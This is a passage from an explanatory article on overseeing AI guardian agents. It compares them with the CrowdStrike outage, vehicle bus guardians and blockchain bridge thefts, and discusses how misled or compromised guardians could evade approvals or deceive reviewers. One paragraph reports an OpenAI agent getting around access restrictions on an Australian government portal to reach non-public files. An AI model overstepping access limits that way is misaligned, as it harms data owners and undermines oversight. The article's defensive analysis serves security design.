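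Microsoft has documented some of the controls on its Project Perception agents. United Nations University's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* reviewed the documentation in August, before the guardians were added. The agents have their own identities and permissions, and only people with certain roles may deploy or configure them. The system records what the agents do and recommend, along with every human approval. A person can reject a recommendation or stop the session. On its product page, Microsoft also promises human sign-off for every high-impact action.

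These measures should help against a guardian that makes mistakes, and they give investigators evidence to examine after an attack. But press accounts of the October launch don't mention a separate monitor for the guardians, a rule for what happens to the other agents when a guardian goes offline, or anything that would stop an attacker from using a guardian's legitimate permissions. The United Nations University review found no public record of how well the approvals and logs work when a security agent is wrong, manipulated or acting on bad signals.

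Abdo's principle ought to apply to the guardians as well, since they also run on models. Microsoft says it surrounds unpredictable models with fixed controls and independent evidence. For a guardian, this could mean that ordinary code limits which restrictions it may impose or lift, whatever the model outputs. Without such limits, an attacker who misled a green agent might get it to loosen the settings it was meant to harden. Red agents also need protection, because their lists of a company's weaknesses would be useful to anyone planning an attack.

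Human approval also offers less protection if a compromised system decides when to ask for it. Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report similarly calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk", according to Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*. Suppose the guardian in the battery network must refer every order above $5,000 to a manager. A corrupt guardian can sign the order without referring it. To prevent this, the payment agent itself would have to require the manager's signature on any large order.

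### Independent oversight and logs

Gartner advises companies to monitor their guardians in real time and keep "immutable, timestamped logs" of what they do, IT Brew reported.

An engineer can make a log hard to alter secretly by adding to each entry a short code computed from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. The company also needs a copy of the log outside the guardian's control, because an attacker who holds the only copy can recompute all the codes.

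Such a log preserves false entries as well as true ones, so the company should compare it with a second record. If someone uses the guardian's stolen key to sign a payment, the payment agent's log will contain an approval that is missing from the guardian's log.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* recommends that each log entry include the decision, the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval. The policy version would help an investigator find every payment that a guardian approved under altered rules.

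Someone must also act on the records promptly. The same article describes how, on June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and reached non-public files. Services Australia, the agency concerned, learned of it twelve weeks later, on September 10. In a separate test at the UK's AI Security Institute, monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

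Gartner also expects the market to grow quickly. It estimates that companies spend less than 1% of their AI agent budgets on guardians, and forecasts 5–7% by 2028. It predicts that by 2029, guardians will make about half of the older security systems that protect agent activity unnecessary at more than 70% of companies. Gartner sells research and advice on this market, so it benefits from interest in the category it named. Microsoft, which sells guardians, also has a financial interest.

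If the 2029 forecast comes true, the guardians' own security will matter more. A company that retires half of its older systems saves money and has fewer alerts to reconcile, but it loses checks that might catch an attack after a guardian fails.

### One policy for many agents

Companies like to set a rule once and apply it everywhere. Microsoft offers templates that security teams can use to define policies for the whole organisation, and administrators then enforce those policies as they add new agents. This prevents a forgotten agent from running with no rules, but it also means that one bad edit can affect every agent under the policy.

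Suppose a company runs 40 purchasing networks like the one in the example, each with its own guardian, and all 40 guardians load the same policy. An intruder who changes that policy can raise the order limit from $10,000 to $100,000 in every network without breaking into any of the guardians. If the intruder can then get one fraudulent order into each network, the possible loss rises from about $400,000 to about $4 million.

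A quorum gives no protection here, because guardians that load the same altered policy can all approve the same theft.

Loosening a policy is harder to notice than tightening it. If someone cuts the order limit to $100, purchases stop and people complain within the hour. If someone raises it to $100,000, every legitimate order still goes through, so the company may notice nothing until a theft occurs.

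Instead of changing the limits, an attacker can change which actions need approval. Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries* sorts a coding agent's actions by risk. Changes to documentation are low-risk and can be fully automatic, while releasing software to customers is critical and requires explicit reviewers and evidence for an audit. Anyone who can reclassify releases as low-risk can remove the reviewers without changing the approval system.

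*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, which warned about identical thresholds, describes other ways to defeat approval. In one scenario, the approval screen shows "Update customer record" when the agent is about to modify a production database directly. If many agents use the same screen, one misleading label can deceive all their reviewers. The researchers used generative AI to draft about 1,700 possible threats and had an expert review them, so the details and figures in these scenarios are illustrative and don't come from real attacks.

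A company can require two people to approve a policy edit, as it might for a large payment. That would stop an intruder with one stolen account, but it would not catch a mistake that both people overlook.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike, which a Gartner analyst named among the security companies buying up makers of guardian technology, has already shown how far a guardian's failure can spread. Its Falcon sensor runs on each customer's computers, watches for signs of attack and blocks malicious software. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to the sensor sent more than 8 million Windows machines into repeated restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. No attacker was involved, and CrowdStrike had released the update as part of its regular operations.

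CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch between the sensor's code and a new type of detection rule. The company had added the rule type in February 2024 to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The rule type's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

The mismatch did no harm at first because every rule of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. This was true of the rules in CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases, the rule in its stress test, and the first few rules it sent to customers.

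One of two new rules that CrowdStrike released on July 19 did require a particular value for the 21st input. The failure then took three steps:

1. A program called the Content Validator checked the new rules before release. It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs, as the definition stated, and passed them.
2. The sensors downloaded the rules. When Windows next sent a notification of the relevant kind, each sensor tried to compare the 21st input with the value in the rule.
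3. The sensor read past the end of its list of 20 inputs and tried to use whatever it found there as a memory address. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

The Content Validator was in effect a guardian for updates to the sensor, which was itself a guardian. It failed because it compared the update's rules with a written definition and never ran them on the sensor's actual code. Securing its keys, software and inputs would not have stopped it from approving the update.

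#### Why the damage was so wide

Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the machine. There it can detect programs starting and files changing, and can stop malware before it does anything. Running in the kernel also makes the sensor's errors more serious. When an ordinary program reads an invalid memory address, Windows can usually close that program and carry on, but the same error in the kernel crashes the whole machine.

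Restarting did not solve the problem. The sensor loads early in start-up to catch malware that also launches early, so a machine that restarted with the faulty file still in place could crash again.

Microsoft had tested and certified the sensor's software, but the certification could only cover the rule files that existed at the time. CrowdStrike sends new rules separately, classed as configuration data, so that it can respond to new attacks without changing the sensor's code. On July 19 the distinction between data and code made little practical difference, because the new data triggered an error in the old code that had never been triggered before.

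CrowdStrike also did not release the rules in stages, so a very large number of machines received the same fault before anyone could learn from the first crashes. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they do not use that file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% of the usual number of Windows sensors were back online by July 24, and about 99% by July 29, ten days after the update.

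CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concluded that an attacker could not have used the same flaw to take over machines, because the error only let the sensor read from the wrong place. But an attacker able to send their own rules to every sensor could have reached the same machines as the faulty update.

### What staged release changes

After the outage, CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list. It began testing every new rule before release, hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code, and gave customers more control over when and where they receive updates. It also began releasing rules in stages, starting with a small group of machines and watching the results before sending the rule to the next, larger group. If something goes wrong, CrowdStrike withdraws the rule.

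If a fault appears in the first group, CrowdStrike could stop the release before it reaches the other machines. Suppose 8 million machines are due to receive an update and the first group contains 0.1% of them. A fault like the one in July 2024 would then crash 8,000 machines instead of all 8 million.

Releasing updates in stages delays protection for some machines. With three waiting periods of four hours each, the last machines would get a new defence 12 hours after the first, and an attack that was already spreading might reach them before then. A company could shorten the waits in an emergency, though rushed updates probably contain more mistakes.

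Staged release is best at finding quick, obvious faults. A machine that crashes stops reporting, and CrowdStrike can see this within minutes. An altered policy that makes a guardian too permissive causes no crashes and possibly fewer alerts, so the first group may look healthier than before. To catch this kind of change, the company would need to send the first guardians orders they should refuse, such as a payment to an unknown seller, and halt the release if any guardian approves one.

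A company can also stage updates within a quorum of guardians. A 5 of 7 quorum can lose two guardians and still approve payments, so the company should update at most two at a time and wait before updating the next. In general, it can update n − k guardians of a k of n quorum at once without risking a halt. If a faulty update makes two guardians approve everything, an attacker still needs three more approvals. With a single guardian, n − k is zero, so any faulty update can stop all payments.

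### When the guardian is unavailable

When the sensors crashed, they also crashed the computers they ran on, which amounts to an extreme form of failing closed. Few customers would have chosen this for a computer at a hospital or an airport, where an hour without malware protection may well do less harm than an hour without the computer. Failing closed makes more sense for the payment agent in the battery network, because it handles money that the company may never get back.

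Suppose the company places 20 orders a day, loses $50 for each order delayed by a day, and has $200,000 in its account. If the guardian is down for a day and the payment agent fails closed, the company loses 20 × $50, or $1,000. If the payment agent fails open, every order goes through on time, but nothing enforces the $10,000 limit, so an attacker who already controls the buyer could empty the account.

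Let D be the cost of delay, L the possible theft, and p the probability that an attacker is in a position to exploit the outage. Failing open is cheaper on average when

pL < D.

With these figures, p has to be below 0.5% for failing open to be the better choice. If the guardian crashes by accident and there is only a 0.1% chance that an attacker controls the buyer that day, failing open has an expected cost of $200 and looks better.

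This calculation is wrong if the attacker can cause the outage. Someone who has taken over the buyer and knows that the payment agent fails open has a strong reason to crash the guardian. For that outage p is close to 1, so the expected loss is close to $200,000. The company can't estimate how often this will happen from records of accidental crashes. The payment agent should therefore fail closed unless the company is confident that an attacker can't take the guardian offline.

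A middle course is to let the payment agent keep paying during an outage, but only sellers that the company has paid before, and only up to $500 an order and $2,000 a day in total. If 12 of the 20 daily orders fit within these limits, the other 8 wait, at a cost of $400. An attacker could take at most $2,000 a day, and only through a known seller. The expected cost is therefore at most $400 + $2,000p, which is lower than the $1,000 cost of failing closed as long as p is below 30%. The payment agent has to store these limits itself, because if they came from the guardian's policy, an intruder could raise them in the same edit that weakened the guardian.

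A person who must approve a payment can be unavailable too. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes an attacker who submits a payment request on a Friday, knowing the system approves it automatically if nobody answers within two hours. The money is gone before the reviewer returns on Monday. The paper recommends rejecting requests that time out, or passing them to another reviewer.

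Failing closed still leaves the company open to disruption. An attacker who crashes the guardian every day costs the company $1,000 a day, and staff with urgent orders will look for a way around the block. If a manager switches off the signature check, the payment agent fails open just when the attacker wants it to. The company can prepare for this with an emergency procedure in which two people sign each urgent order and the payment agent verifies both signatures.

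## Bus guardians in cars and aircraft

Engineers designed guardians for cars and aircraft to check whether it is a computer's turn to transmit. This is much easier than determining whether something is dangerous, which a sentinel or security sensor has to do and will sometimes get wrong.

In cars and aircraft, several small computers share one communication line, called a bus. Some may read the brake pedal while others control the brakes at each wheel. Only one computer can transmit at a time, because simultaneous signals garble each other. The Time-Triggered Architecture, developed largely at the Vienna University of Technology, therefore gives each computer a fixed time slot in a repeating cycle. Every computer has the same timetable and keeps its clock in step with the others.

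If one computer on a shared bus breaks down and transmits constantly, it garbles all the other messages. Engineers call this the babbling-idiot failure. In *Experiences during the Experimental Validation of the Time-Triggered Architecture*, Blanc, Gracia and Gil describe it as the worst case for this type of network because it could shut down an entire control system in a car or an aeroplane.

A bus guardian prevents this by connecting a computer to the line only during that computer's own slot. If the computer babbles, the guardian cuts it off and the others carry on as though it had crashed. Kopetz and Bauer write in *The Time-Triggered Architecture* that the need for an independent guardian became clear when researchers deliberately introduced faults into a prototype. A project with DaimlerChrysler had used the architecture in a demonstration car with electronically controlled brakes by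 1997, and Honeywell chose it for flight control in 2000.

A guardian that checks only timing does not protect against false content. If a faulty sensor reports the wrong brake pressure in its own time slot, the guardian lets the message through.

### Local guardians

In the bus layout, each computer has two guardians beside it, one for each of two parallel buses. Kopetz and Bauer write that a guardian should ideally have its own clock and power supply and sit some distance from the computer it protects.

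The separate clock matters most for the babbling-idiot failure. Suppose each slot lasts one millisecond and a computer's clock runs fast until it is a full millisecond ahead. The computer then transmits during the slot before its own. A guardian with an accurate clock blocks the message, but a guardian that shares the computer's clock makes the same error and opens the line one slot early, which is a common-cause failure. A shared power supply creates a similar risk. Physical distance between the two devices protects against damage that would destroy both, such as a fire or a leak.

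Making a computer and its two guardians fully independent is expensive, because they need three chip packages, three clocks and three power supplies. To save money, the designers of the prototype put the guardians on the same chip as the computer. Kopetz and Bauer considered this sufficient for a machine that can stop safely, such as a train, because the network can detect that its assumptions about faults no longer hold and bring the machine to a safe state. For systems that have to keep working, such as an aircraft in flight, they recommended moving the guardians away from the computers.

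Blanc and colleagues tested a network in which each local guardian had a separate 16 MHz oscillator as its clock. They disturbed one guardian's oscillator 1,000 times while messages were being sent or received. The guardian detected the disturbances and in effect failed closed. Its computer dropped out and needed several cycles to rejoin the network, but no messages collided. This is good evidence for the design, though 1,000 trials without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to about 0.3%.

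Even a brief loss of one computer's messages can be dangerous in a braking system. Kopetz and Bauer describe a car with one computer at each wheel. If one brake fails, its wheel turns freely and the other three computers redistribute the braking force. If the computer at the right rear wheel can receive messages but not send them, the other three treat it as failed, while it receives all their messages and detects no fault. The four computers then have conflicting information about which wheels are braking. A guardian that wrongly blocks a healthy computer would have the same effect.

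To deal with this, the network continuously checks which computers are taking part, so that a computer can learn that the others have excluded it. Kopetz and Bauer suspected that a fatal accident could happen if the disagreement lasted longer than a few measurement cycles.

### Central guardians

In the alternative layout, a star, each computer has its own cable to a central device called the star coupler, which passes messages on to all the other computers. The coupler contains the guardian and accepts messages from each computer only during that computer's slot. If a computer babbles, it fills its own cable with noise, but the coupler doesn't pass the noise on outside that slot.

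This separates the guardian from every computer it protects. It is also cheaper, because full independence for n computers takes n + 2 chip packages in the star and 3n in the bus layout. A network of ten computers would need 12 packages instead of 30.

The 2 stands for two couplers. A lone coupler could disconnect every computer in the vehicle if it broke, whereas a broken local guardian affects only its neighbour. The star therefore has two complete channels, each with its own coupler. Computers can send important messages over both, and a receiver needs only one good copy. *Improving Availability of Time-Triggered Networks* (2003) presents the pair of couplers as a way to make electronic steering and braking reliable enough to use without a mechanical backup.

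Two channels protect well against blocked messages but less well against false ones. They follow a 1 of 2 quorum rule, so a fault has to stop both couplers to block a message, but one coupler is enough to deliver a false one. If the channels carry different messages that both look valid, the receiver has no third copy to break the tie. The design therefore depends on a faulty coupler being unable to produce a message that looks valid.

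Each message carries a checksum, a short code that the sender computes from the contents. If a coupler damages the message, the checksum almost certainly no longer matches, and the receiver discards the message. The effect is the same as if the coupler had sent nothing, and the second channel can still deliver the message.

### Testing the two layouts

Sivencrona, Johannessen and colleagues (2003) tested the architecture in bus networks of four and five computers by bombarding one computer's communication chip with heavy ions, charged particles that flip bits in its memory at random. *Heavy-ion Fault Injection in the Time-triggered Communication Protocol* reports that faults in that one chip could disrupt healthy computers and endanger the whole network.

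NASA's *System Agreement Failures* reports that, in the most common serious failure, the damaged chip sent its messages very slightly too early or too late instead of babbling. No two clocks agree perfectly, so computers with fast clocks accepted a slightly early message and those with slow clocks rejected it. This is a Byzantine fault, because healthy nodes reached different conclusions about the same transmission.

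The network's safety mechanisms then made the problem worse. Computers that disagreed about the message stopped accepting each other's messages, which split the network into two groups. Before its next transmission, each computer checked whether it was in the smaller group and was supposed to shut down if it was. That works well for a momentary fault. But when the fault persisted and the damaged chip was in the larger group, healthy computers shut down and the damaged one kept running. It then split the remaining group in the same way, and in several tests the whole system eventually failed.

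A central guardian can prevent the split by making one decision for all the receivers. If the coupler accepts a slightly early message, it can send a clean copy with corrected timing, which every healthy receiver should accept. If it rejects the message, no receiver on that channel gets it.

Ademaj, Sivencrona and colleagues compared the two layouts directly in *Evaluation of Fault Handling of the Time-Triggered Architecture* (2003). They introduced faults with heavy ions and with software that altered the chip's data. In the bus layout, errors spread from the faulty computer to healthy ones. No errors spread when they repeated the experiments in the star layout. This is strong evidence that the star layout handles faults in ordinary computers better. It is much weaker evidence about faults in the couplers, because the experiments that had caused errors to spread in the bus layout targeted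 a computer.

Slightly faulty signals also occur outside the laboratory. On May 13, 2008, while crews were fuelling a space shuttle, one of its four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the others, and during troubleshooting the last two disagreed with each other as well. All four computers were healthy, and NASA traced the problem to a cracked diode in a unit that supplied them with data. The crack shortened some of the electrical pulses, and the computers' receivers differed in how short a pulse they could detect.

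#### A flaw in every computer

Some failures had nothing to do with timing. Blanc and colleagues injected thousands of faults into a simulation of the first version of the communication chip. Depending on the part of the chip, 37% to 39% of the faults produced an error, and 1.1% to 2.6% of those errors led to a failure. Fewer than one fault in 100 therefore caused a failure, but each failure shut down the entire network.

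The cause was a mistake in the procedure for shutting down the smaller group. In the tested timetable, the first computer sent its first message over only one channel. If a fault gave this message a bad checksum, all the other computers correctly rejected it. The faulty procedure then made every computer stop transmitting. A timing guardian would not have helped, since the message arrived in the right slot. Adding more computers would not have helped either, because they would all have run the same procedure.

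The manufacturer, TTTech, fixed the mistake in the second version of the chip. Blanc and colleagues then injected 1,000 faults into each of three parts of the new design and found no such failure.

### A coupler that replays messages

A coupler that acts as a central guardian could inspect a whole message before passing it on if it had room to store it, and Kopetz and Bauer count the possibility of extra monitoring among the star's advantages. But a faulty coupler could then send a stored message at the wrong time.

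In *Fault Tolerance Tradeoffs in Moving from Decentralized to Centralized Embedded Systems*, Morris, Kroening and Koopman (2004) modelled couplers with different levels of control and compared the effects of faults in the coupler itself. They found that a coupler able to store entire messages could cause failures while the network was starting up or a computer was joining it.

These are vulnerable moments because a computer that has just switched on must work out from the messages it receives which slot is current. A replay could mislead it, as a simplified example with four computers and four slots shows. Computers 1 and 2 are running, computer 3 is off, and computer 4 is about to join. Coupler A is faulty and coupler B is healthy.

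1. In slot 1, computer 1 sends a message that identifies the current slot as slot 1. Coupler A delivers it and keeps a copy.
2. Slot 3 should be empty, because computer 3 is off. Coupler A sends the copy during this slot. Coupler B sends nothing, so no message on the other channel contradicts it.
3. Computer 4 switches on and receives the copy. The checksum is correct, so computer 4 concludes that this is slot 1. It is now two slots behind the others.
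4. In the real slot 4, computer 4 expects a message from computer 2 and receives nothing. In the next real slot 1, it expects a message from computer 3 but receives one from computer 1, which it rejects because the slot number is wrong.
5. In the real slot 2, computer 4 believes that its own turn has come. Before transmitting, it checks whether it agrees with the others. It has accepted no messages since joining, so it shuts down.

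Computer 4 has no fault, and coupler A never altered a message. If coupler A repeats the replay in every cycle, computer 4 may never join. A coupler without enough memory to store a whole message could not replay one. It could send part of an old message or random noise in slot 3, but the checksum would almost certainly be wrong, so computer 4 would keep waiting.

#### How much memory is safe

A coupler that corrects the timing of messages needs some memory, because its clock and the sender's clock run at slightly different speeds. If the coupler transmits more slowly than the sender, bits pile up inside it. If it transmits faster, it has to collect some bits first so that it does not run out halfway through. Let L be the length of the longest message in bits and d the largest relative difference between the two clocks. The coupler must then be able to hold roughly

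dL

bits. To make replay impossible, this has to be less than the length of the shortest message, m, which gives

L < m/d.

If the shortest message has 40 bits and the clocks may differ by 1%, the longest message must have fewer than 4,000 bits. If the clocks differ by at most 0.1%, the limit rises to 40,000 bits. Morris and colleagues likewise found that limiting a coupler's memory restricts the rest of the design. A safer guardian may therefore require shorter messages or more accurate clocks.

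### Limiting what a guardian can do

The replay problem suggests that guardians in general should be able to block messages but not create, change or repeat them, because a guardian that can produce valid messages can do harm by itself. A guardian that can only block may still block too much, which a second channel can cover, or too little, which does harm only if another node is misbehaving at the same time.

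The guardian in the battery purchase partly breaks this rule, because its signature alone can release a payment. The company could also require the buyer's signature on the order. A compromised guardian could then refuse orders but could not spend money unless the buyer had signed.

The payment agent would also need protection against replays. Suppose someone sends the same genuine, fully signed order for $2,400 five times. The signatures are valid each time, so the agent pays $12,000 for one delivery of batteries. If each order has a unique number, the agent can keep a list of the numbers it has paid and reject the copies.

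The rule works less well when silence is itself dangerous. If the payment agent receives no approvals, the company waits for its batteries. If the wheel computers receive no message from the brake pedal, the car may not stop, even though the network has lost only liveness. The star therefore needs its second coupler, however simple the first one is. For the same reason, NASA requires engineers who use a central guardian to show through exhaustive testing that it fails in detectable ways and does not undermine the checksums.

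Fixed slots also make a bus guardian's work easy, but many networks, including CAN, a type of bus common in cars, let nodes transmit whenever they have something to send. Broster and Burns, in *An Analysable Bus-Guardian for Event-Triggered Communication*, showed that a guardian in such a network cannot detect every babbling node, but can keep the effect of undetected ones small and predictable. Suppose a guardian allows a node one message every 10 milliseconds, and each message occupies the line for half a millisecond. A faulty node that stays within the limit goes unnoticed, but it uses at most 5% of the line's time, and engineers can plan for that loss.

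AI agents also send messages at irregular times, so this is the closer comparison. A daily spending cap, like the one suggested for guardian outages, limits the loss from bad orders in the same way.

### When someone chooses the fault

All these experiments concern accidental faults. The designers assumed that one part would fail at a time, and the researchers usually chose faults at random, but an attacker can choose the one fault that works.

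As with guardian outages, the rate of accidental failures is therefore a poor guide to the risk of attack. An attacker who knew about the mistake in the first version of the chip could have shut down the network by sending a first message with a bad checksum. Likewise, an attacker who controlled one computer could send messages at the very edge of that computer's slot to divide the others.

Checksums don't protect against deliberate forgery, because anyone who knows the formula can compute a correct one. A coupler under an attacker's control could alter the brake pressure in a message and attach a matching checksum, provided it had enough memory and processing power. Signatures would expose the change, as long as the coupler did not hold the senders' keys. They would not stop the replay to computer 4, since an old message keeps its valid signature. Computer 4 would also need to check that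 the message was fresh, for example by sending out a random number when it switched on and accepting only a signed reply containing that number.

The second coupler also gives less protection against an attacker if both couplers run the same software, because the attacker may be able to compromise both through the same flaw. The attacker can also wait until the car is travelling fast before blocking both channels.

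Limits on a guardian's abilities are most useful if an attacker cannot remove them. If a coupler has enough memory to store a message but its program forbids replays, an attacker who replaces the program can replay messages. If the coupler has memory for only 39 bits and the shortest message has 40, it cannot store a whole message to replay, whatever software it runs. Most AI guardians run on general-purpose computers with far more memory and network access than their task requires, so other nodes, such as the payment agent, have to enforce the limits.

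## Wormhole and Ronin: corrupting a quorum of guardians

Blockchain bridges rely on guardians that run on general-purpose computers and approve irreversible payments. Several large thefts exploited flaws in how a bridge counted its guardians' signatures or in who held the keys.

A blockchain is a shared record of accounts and payments that many computers maintain. Some blockchains run smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. A smart contract can read only its own blockchain's record, so one on Solana cannot check whether somebody made a deposit on Ethereum.

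A bridge gets around this limit. Suppose Ana has 10 ETH, Ethereum's currency, and wants to use it on Solana:

1. She sends the 10 ETH to the bridge's contract on Ethereum, which locks it and publishes a record of the deposit.
2. The bridge's guardians read the record and sign a message confirming the deposit.
3. A contract on Solana verifies the signatures and creates 10 wrapped ETH, tokens that their holder can later exchange for the locked currency.

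When Ana wants her ETH back, the contract on Solana destroys the wrapped tokens, the guardians sign another message, and the contract on Ethereum releases the ETH. The guardians are also oracles, because neither contract can check their report.

The locked money backs all the wrapped tokens on other blockchains, so a popular bridge may hold hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Count of Monte Crypto*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) estimate that thieves took more than $2.6 billion from such bridges between 2021 and 2023.

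### Thirteen of nineteen

Wormhole, one of the busiest bridges, has 19 guardians. Each belongs to a company whose business is running validators, the computers that maintain blockchains. The guardians sign separately, and a message becomes valid once 13 have signed it. According to Wormhole's *Core Security Assumptions*, the service that delivers a signed message does not have to be trusted, because it can delay the message but cannot change it.

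Under the quorum rule, 13 corrupt guardians can approve anything, and 7 can block everything because only 12 others remain. Two conflicting messages can't both be approved if six or fewer guardians are corrupt, because any two groups of 13 share at least seven members, at least one of whom is honest. Nineteen is the smallest number of guardians that can tolerate six corrupt members under the generals' rule, since 3 × 6 + 1 = 19. A larger group would tolerate more, but Wormhole limits the number because every extra signature makes a message more expensive to verify.

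The guardians also govern the bridge. With the same 13 votes, they can replace members, add new ones and upgrade the contracts that hold the money. A thief with 13 keys could sign false withdrawals, vote out the six honest guardians, or install a contract that pays whoever the thief chooses.

This power also affects recovery from smaller attacks. If six guardians are corrupt, the other 13 can vote them out, but if seven are corrupt, the 12 honest ones are one vote short. The seven cannot steal anything, but they can halt the bridge and block their own removal. The operators would then have to agree on a repair outside the voting system, for instance by getting the contract changed on each blockchain.

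### A contract that did not check the signatures

In February 2022, an attacker created 120,000 wrapped ETH on Solana without depositing any ETH. Behnke (2022) valued the theft at $326 million. The attacker did not corrupt a guardian or steal a key.

Wormhole's contract on Solana relied on another program to verify the guardians' signatures, then checked for evidence that the program had done so. The function that read this evidence was outdated and did not check where it came from. The attacker supplied false evidence, and the contract accepted a message that the guardians had not signed.

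The 13-of-19 rule assumes that the contract really counts 13 signatures. Without that check, an attacker needs no corrupt guardians at all.

*Missing Sysvar Account Check* reports that Wormhole had already found the problem but had not updated the live contract before the attack. Sophos reported that Jump Crypto, a company that supported Wormhole, replaced all 120,000 ETH with its own money. Users' holdings were backed again only because Jump Crypto had the money and chose to pay.

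Flaws like this caused most of the large bridge thefts that year. Protos' *Bridge hacks back in vogue* (2026) counts six, with combined losses of $1.9 billion, and attributes all but Ronin and another bridge, Harmony, to faulty contracts.

### One old key in place of 13

Wormhole's guardians also run their own blockchain, Wormchain, which hosts some of the bridge's safety checks. In January 2024, the security researcher Marco Hextor reported that one old key could replace all 13 signatures on Wormchain.

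Wormhole's list of guardians has changed over time, and each version should expire when the next one takes over. Hextor found that the first two versions on Wormchain had never expired. Both listed only one guardian, with the same key, so one signature was enough for a quorum and Wormchain would have accepted any message signed with that key.

The mistake arose because nobody had entered an expiry date for the two old guardian lists, which left the field at zero, and Wormchain's code treated a list with a zero there as current. Wormhole's developers had already fixed a similar mistake in the Solana contract, but not on Wormchain. A bridge that connects dozens of blockchains keeps a copy of the guardian list on each of them, so it has to remove an old guardian from every copy.

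Hextor did not have the key, which had reportedly been destroyed before he found the flaw. Wormhole fixed the code within 48 hours and paid him $50,000. There is no sign that anyone exploited the flaw, but until the fix, Wormchain's safety depended on every copy of that one key being gone, which nobody can prove from the blockchain's records.

The key's holder could presumably have used the flaw to change the safety checks on Wormchain, weakening the bridge before another attack. The holder could not have taken the money on Ethereum directly, because the contract there still required 13 signatures.

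According to Wormhole, when the guardians on Wormchain are replaced, the old group keeps producing the chain's blocks until every member of the new group has registered. If one new member is slow to register, a guardian that the others have just voted out keeps its role in producing blocks.

### Ronin: five keys and one company

The Ronin theft came closer to the attack that a quorum is supposed to make difficult. Sky Mavis, the company behind the online game Axie Infinity, created Ronin as a blockchain for the game's players. Nine validators acted as guardians for the bridge between Ronin and Ethereum, and any five could approve a withdrawal.

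On March 23, 2022, an attacker used five validators' signatures to withdraw 173,600 ETH and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth a dollar. Liu and colleagues list the loss as $624 million, the largest of the 12 bridge attacks they studied. The contract worked correctly, since it required five valid signatures and received them.

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, so a single break-in could yield four of the five signatures the attacker needed. According to the company's post-mortem, Ronin's *Back to Building*, the attacker deceived an employee with a targeted message, used the employee's access to enter the company's systems, and reached all four validators from there.

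The fifth validator belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had more users than it could easily handle and asked the DAO to help it process free transactions. The DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March 2022, the attacker used it from inside Sky Mavis's systems to obtain the fifth signature.

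Someone who checked only the number of validators and who owned them would have missed the permission and concluded that Sky Mavis was one signature short.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains why the threshold was only five. Some validators had trouble keeping up with the blockchain, and with a higher threshold their delays could have held up withdrawals. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight. The attacker's five signatures would have been three short of that, but the change also meant that any two validators could stop all withdrawals, when before it took five.

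A threshold of seven would have been more balanced for nine independent validators. The bridge could keep running with two validators missing, and even if two were corrupt, the group could not approve conflicting withdrawals. Under the old threshold of five, a single corrupt validator could have made conflicting approvals possible, because two groups of five out of nine may have only one member in common.

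#### Six days to discovery

Sky Mavis did not notice the theft until March 29, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ETH. By then, both of the attacker's transactions had been public on Ethereum for six days, but the company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals from the bridge.

The bridge's failure to cover withdrawals, a loss of liveness, thus revealed the theft, a loss of safety. Had the attacker left enough money in the bridge for ordinary withdrawals, the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer. Simply comparing the money in the bridge with the tokens it was supposed to back would have exposed the shortage on the first day.

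To repay users, Sky Mavis combined its own funds with $150 million from investors. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers based in North Korea.

In an update two days after the discovery, Sky Mavis called the small number of validators the root cause. It planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. The post-mortem suggests that the number was only part of the problem. Attackers might have needed only one break-in if Sky Mavis had run a hundred validators in its own data centre, but at least five if nine companies had each run one validator with no shared permissions.

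### Chainflip: 150 validators with a common flaw

Chainflip, a service for exchanging currencies across blockchains, had more validators than Ronin's operators hoped for. It divided its signing key among 150 of them, and each signature required 100 of those validators to take part. It also replaced the key every three days, so old pieces soon became useless. On November 21, 2026, an attacker nevertheless used valid signatures to empty its main stores of bitcoin and Ethereum-based tokens.

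Coinzeitung's *Chainflip-Hack traf auch Bitcoin-Tresor* summarises the report that Chainflip published two days later, which put the loss at about $12.6 million. The attacker registered as a validator with the minimum deposit and never joined the active group, but registration alone was enough to connect to the active validators' computers. Chainflip suspected that a flaw in a third-party networking library then let the attacker run code on those computers and collect pieces of the key, but it had not yet confirmed every step.

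If that account is right, this was a common-cause failure, because one flaw could expose the 100 pieces needed for a signature. Replacing the key every three days helps against an attacker who collects the pieces slowly, but an automated attack can collect them all before the next replacement. This theft came about two and a half days after the key was last replaced.

Chainflip also had a sign that something was wrong. Each withdrawal from its Ethereum vault carries a serial number, which normally rises by one and had reached about 315,000. The attacker's withdrawal had a 39-digit number. The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026) reports that, of 299,677 signatures since 2023, no other broke the sequence. A careful thief could have used the next number, so a rule requiring it would not have stopped them. But someone who saw the strange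 number would have known at once that the signature came from outside the normal system.

The other sign came earlier, when the attacker took the first bitcoin about half an hour before emptying the Ethereum store, according to The Block's *Chainflip's losses climb to $12 million after protocol discloses 122.9 BTC theft* (2026). The theft triggered a warning, but Chainflip's system did not automatically escalate it. Pausing all withdrawals in response to the warning might have saved the $4.86 million on Ethereum.

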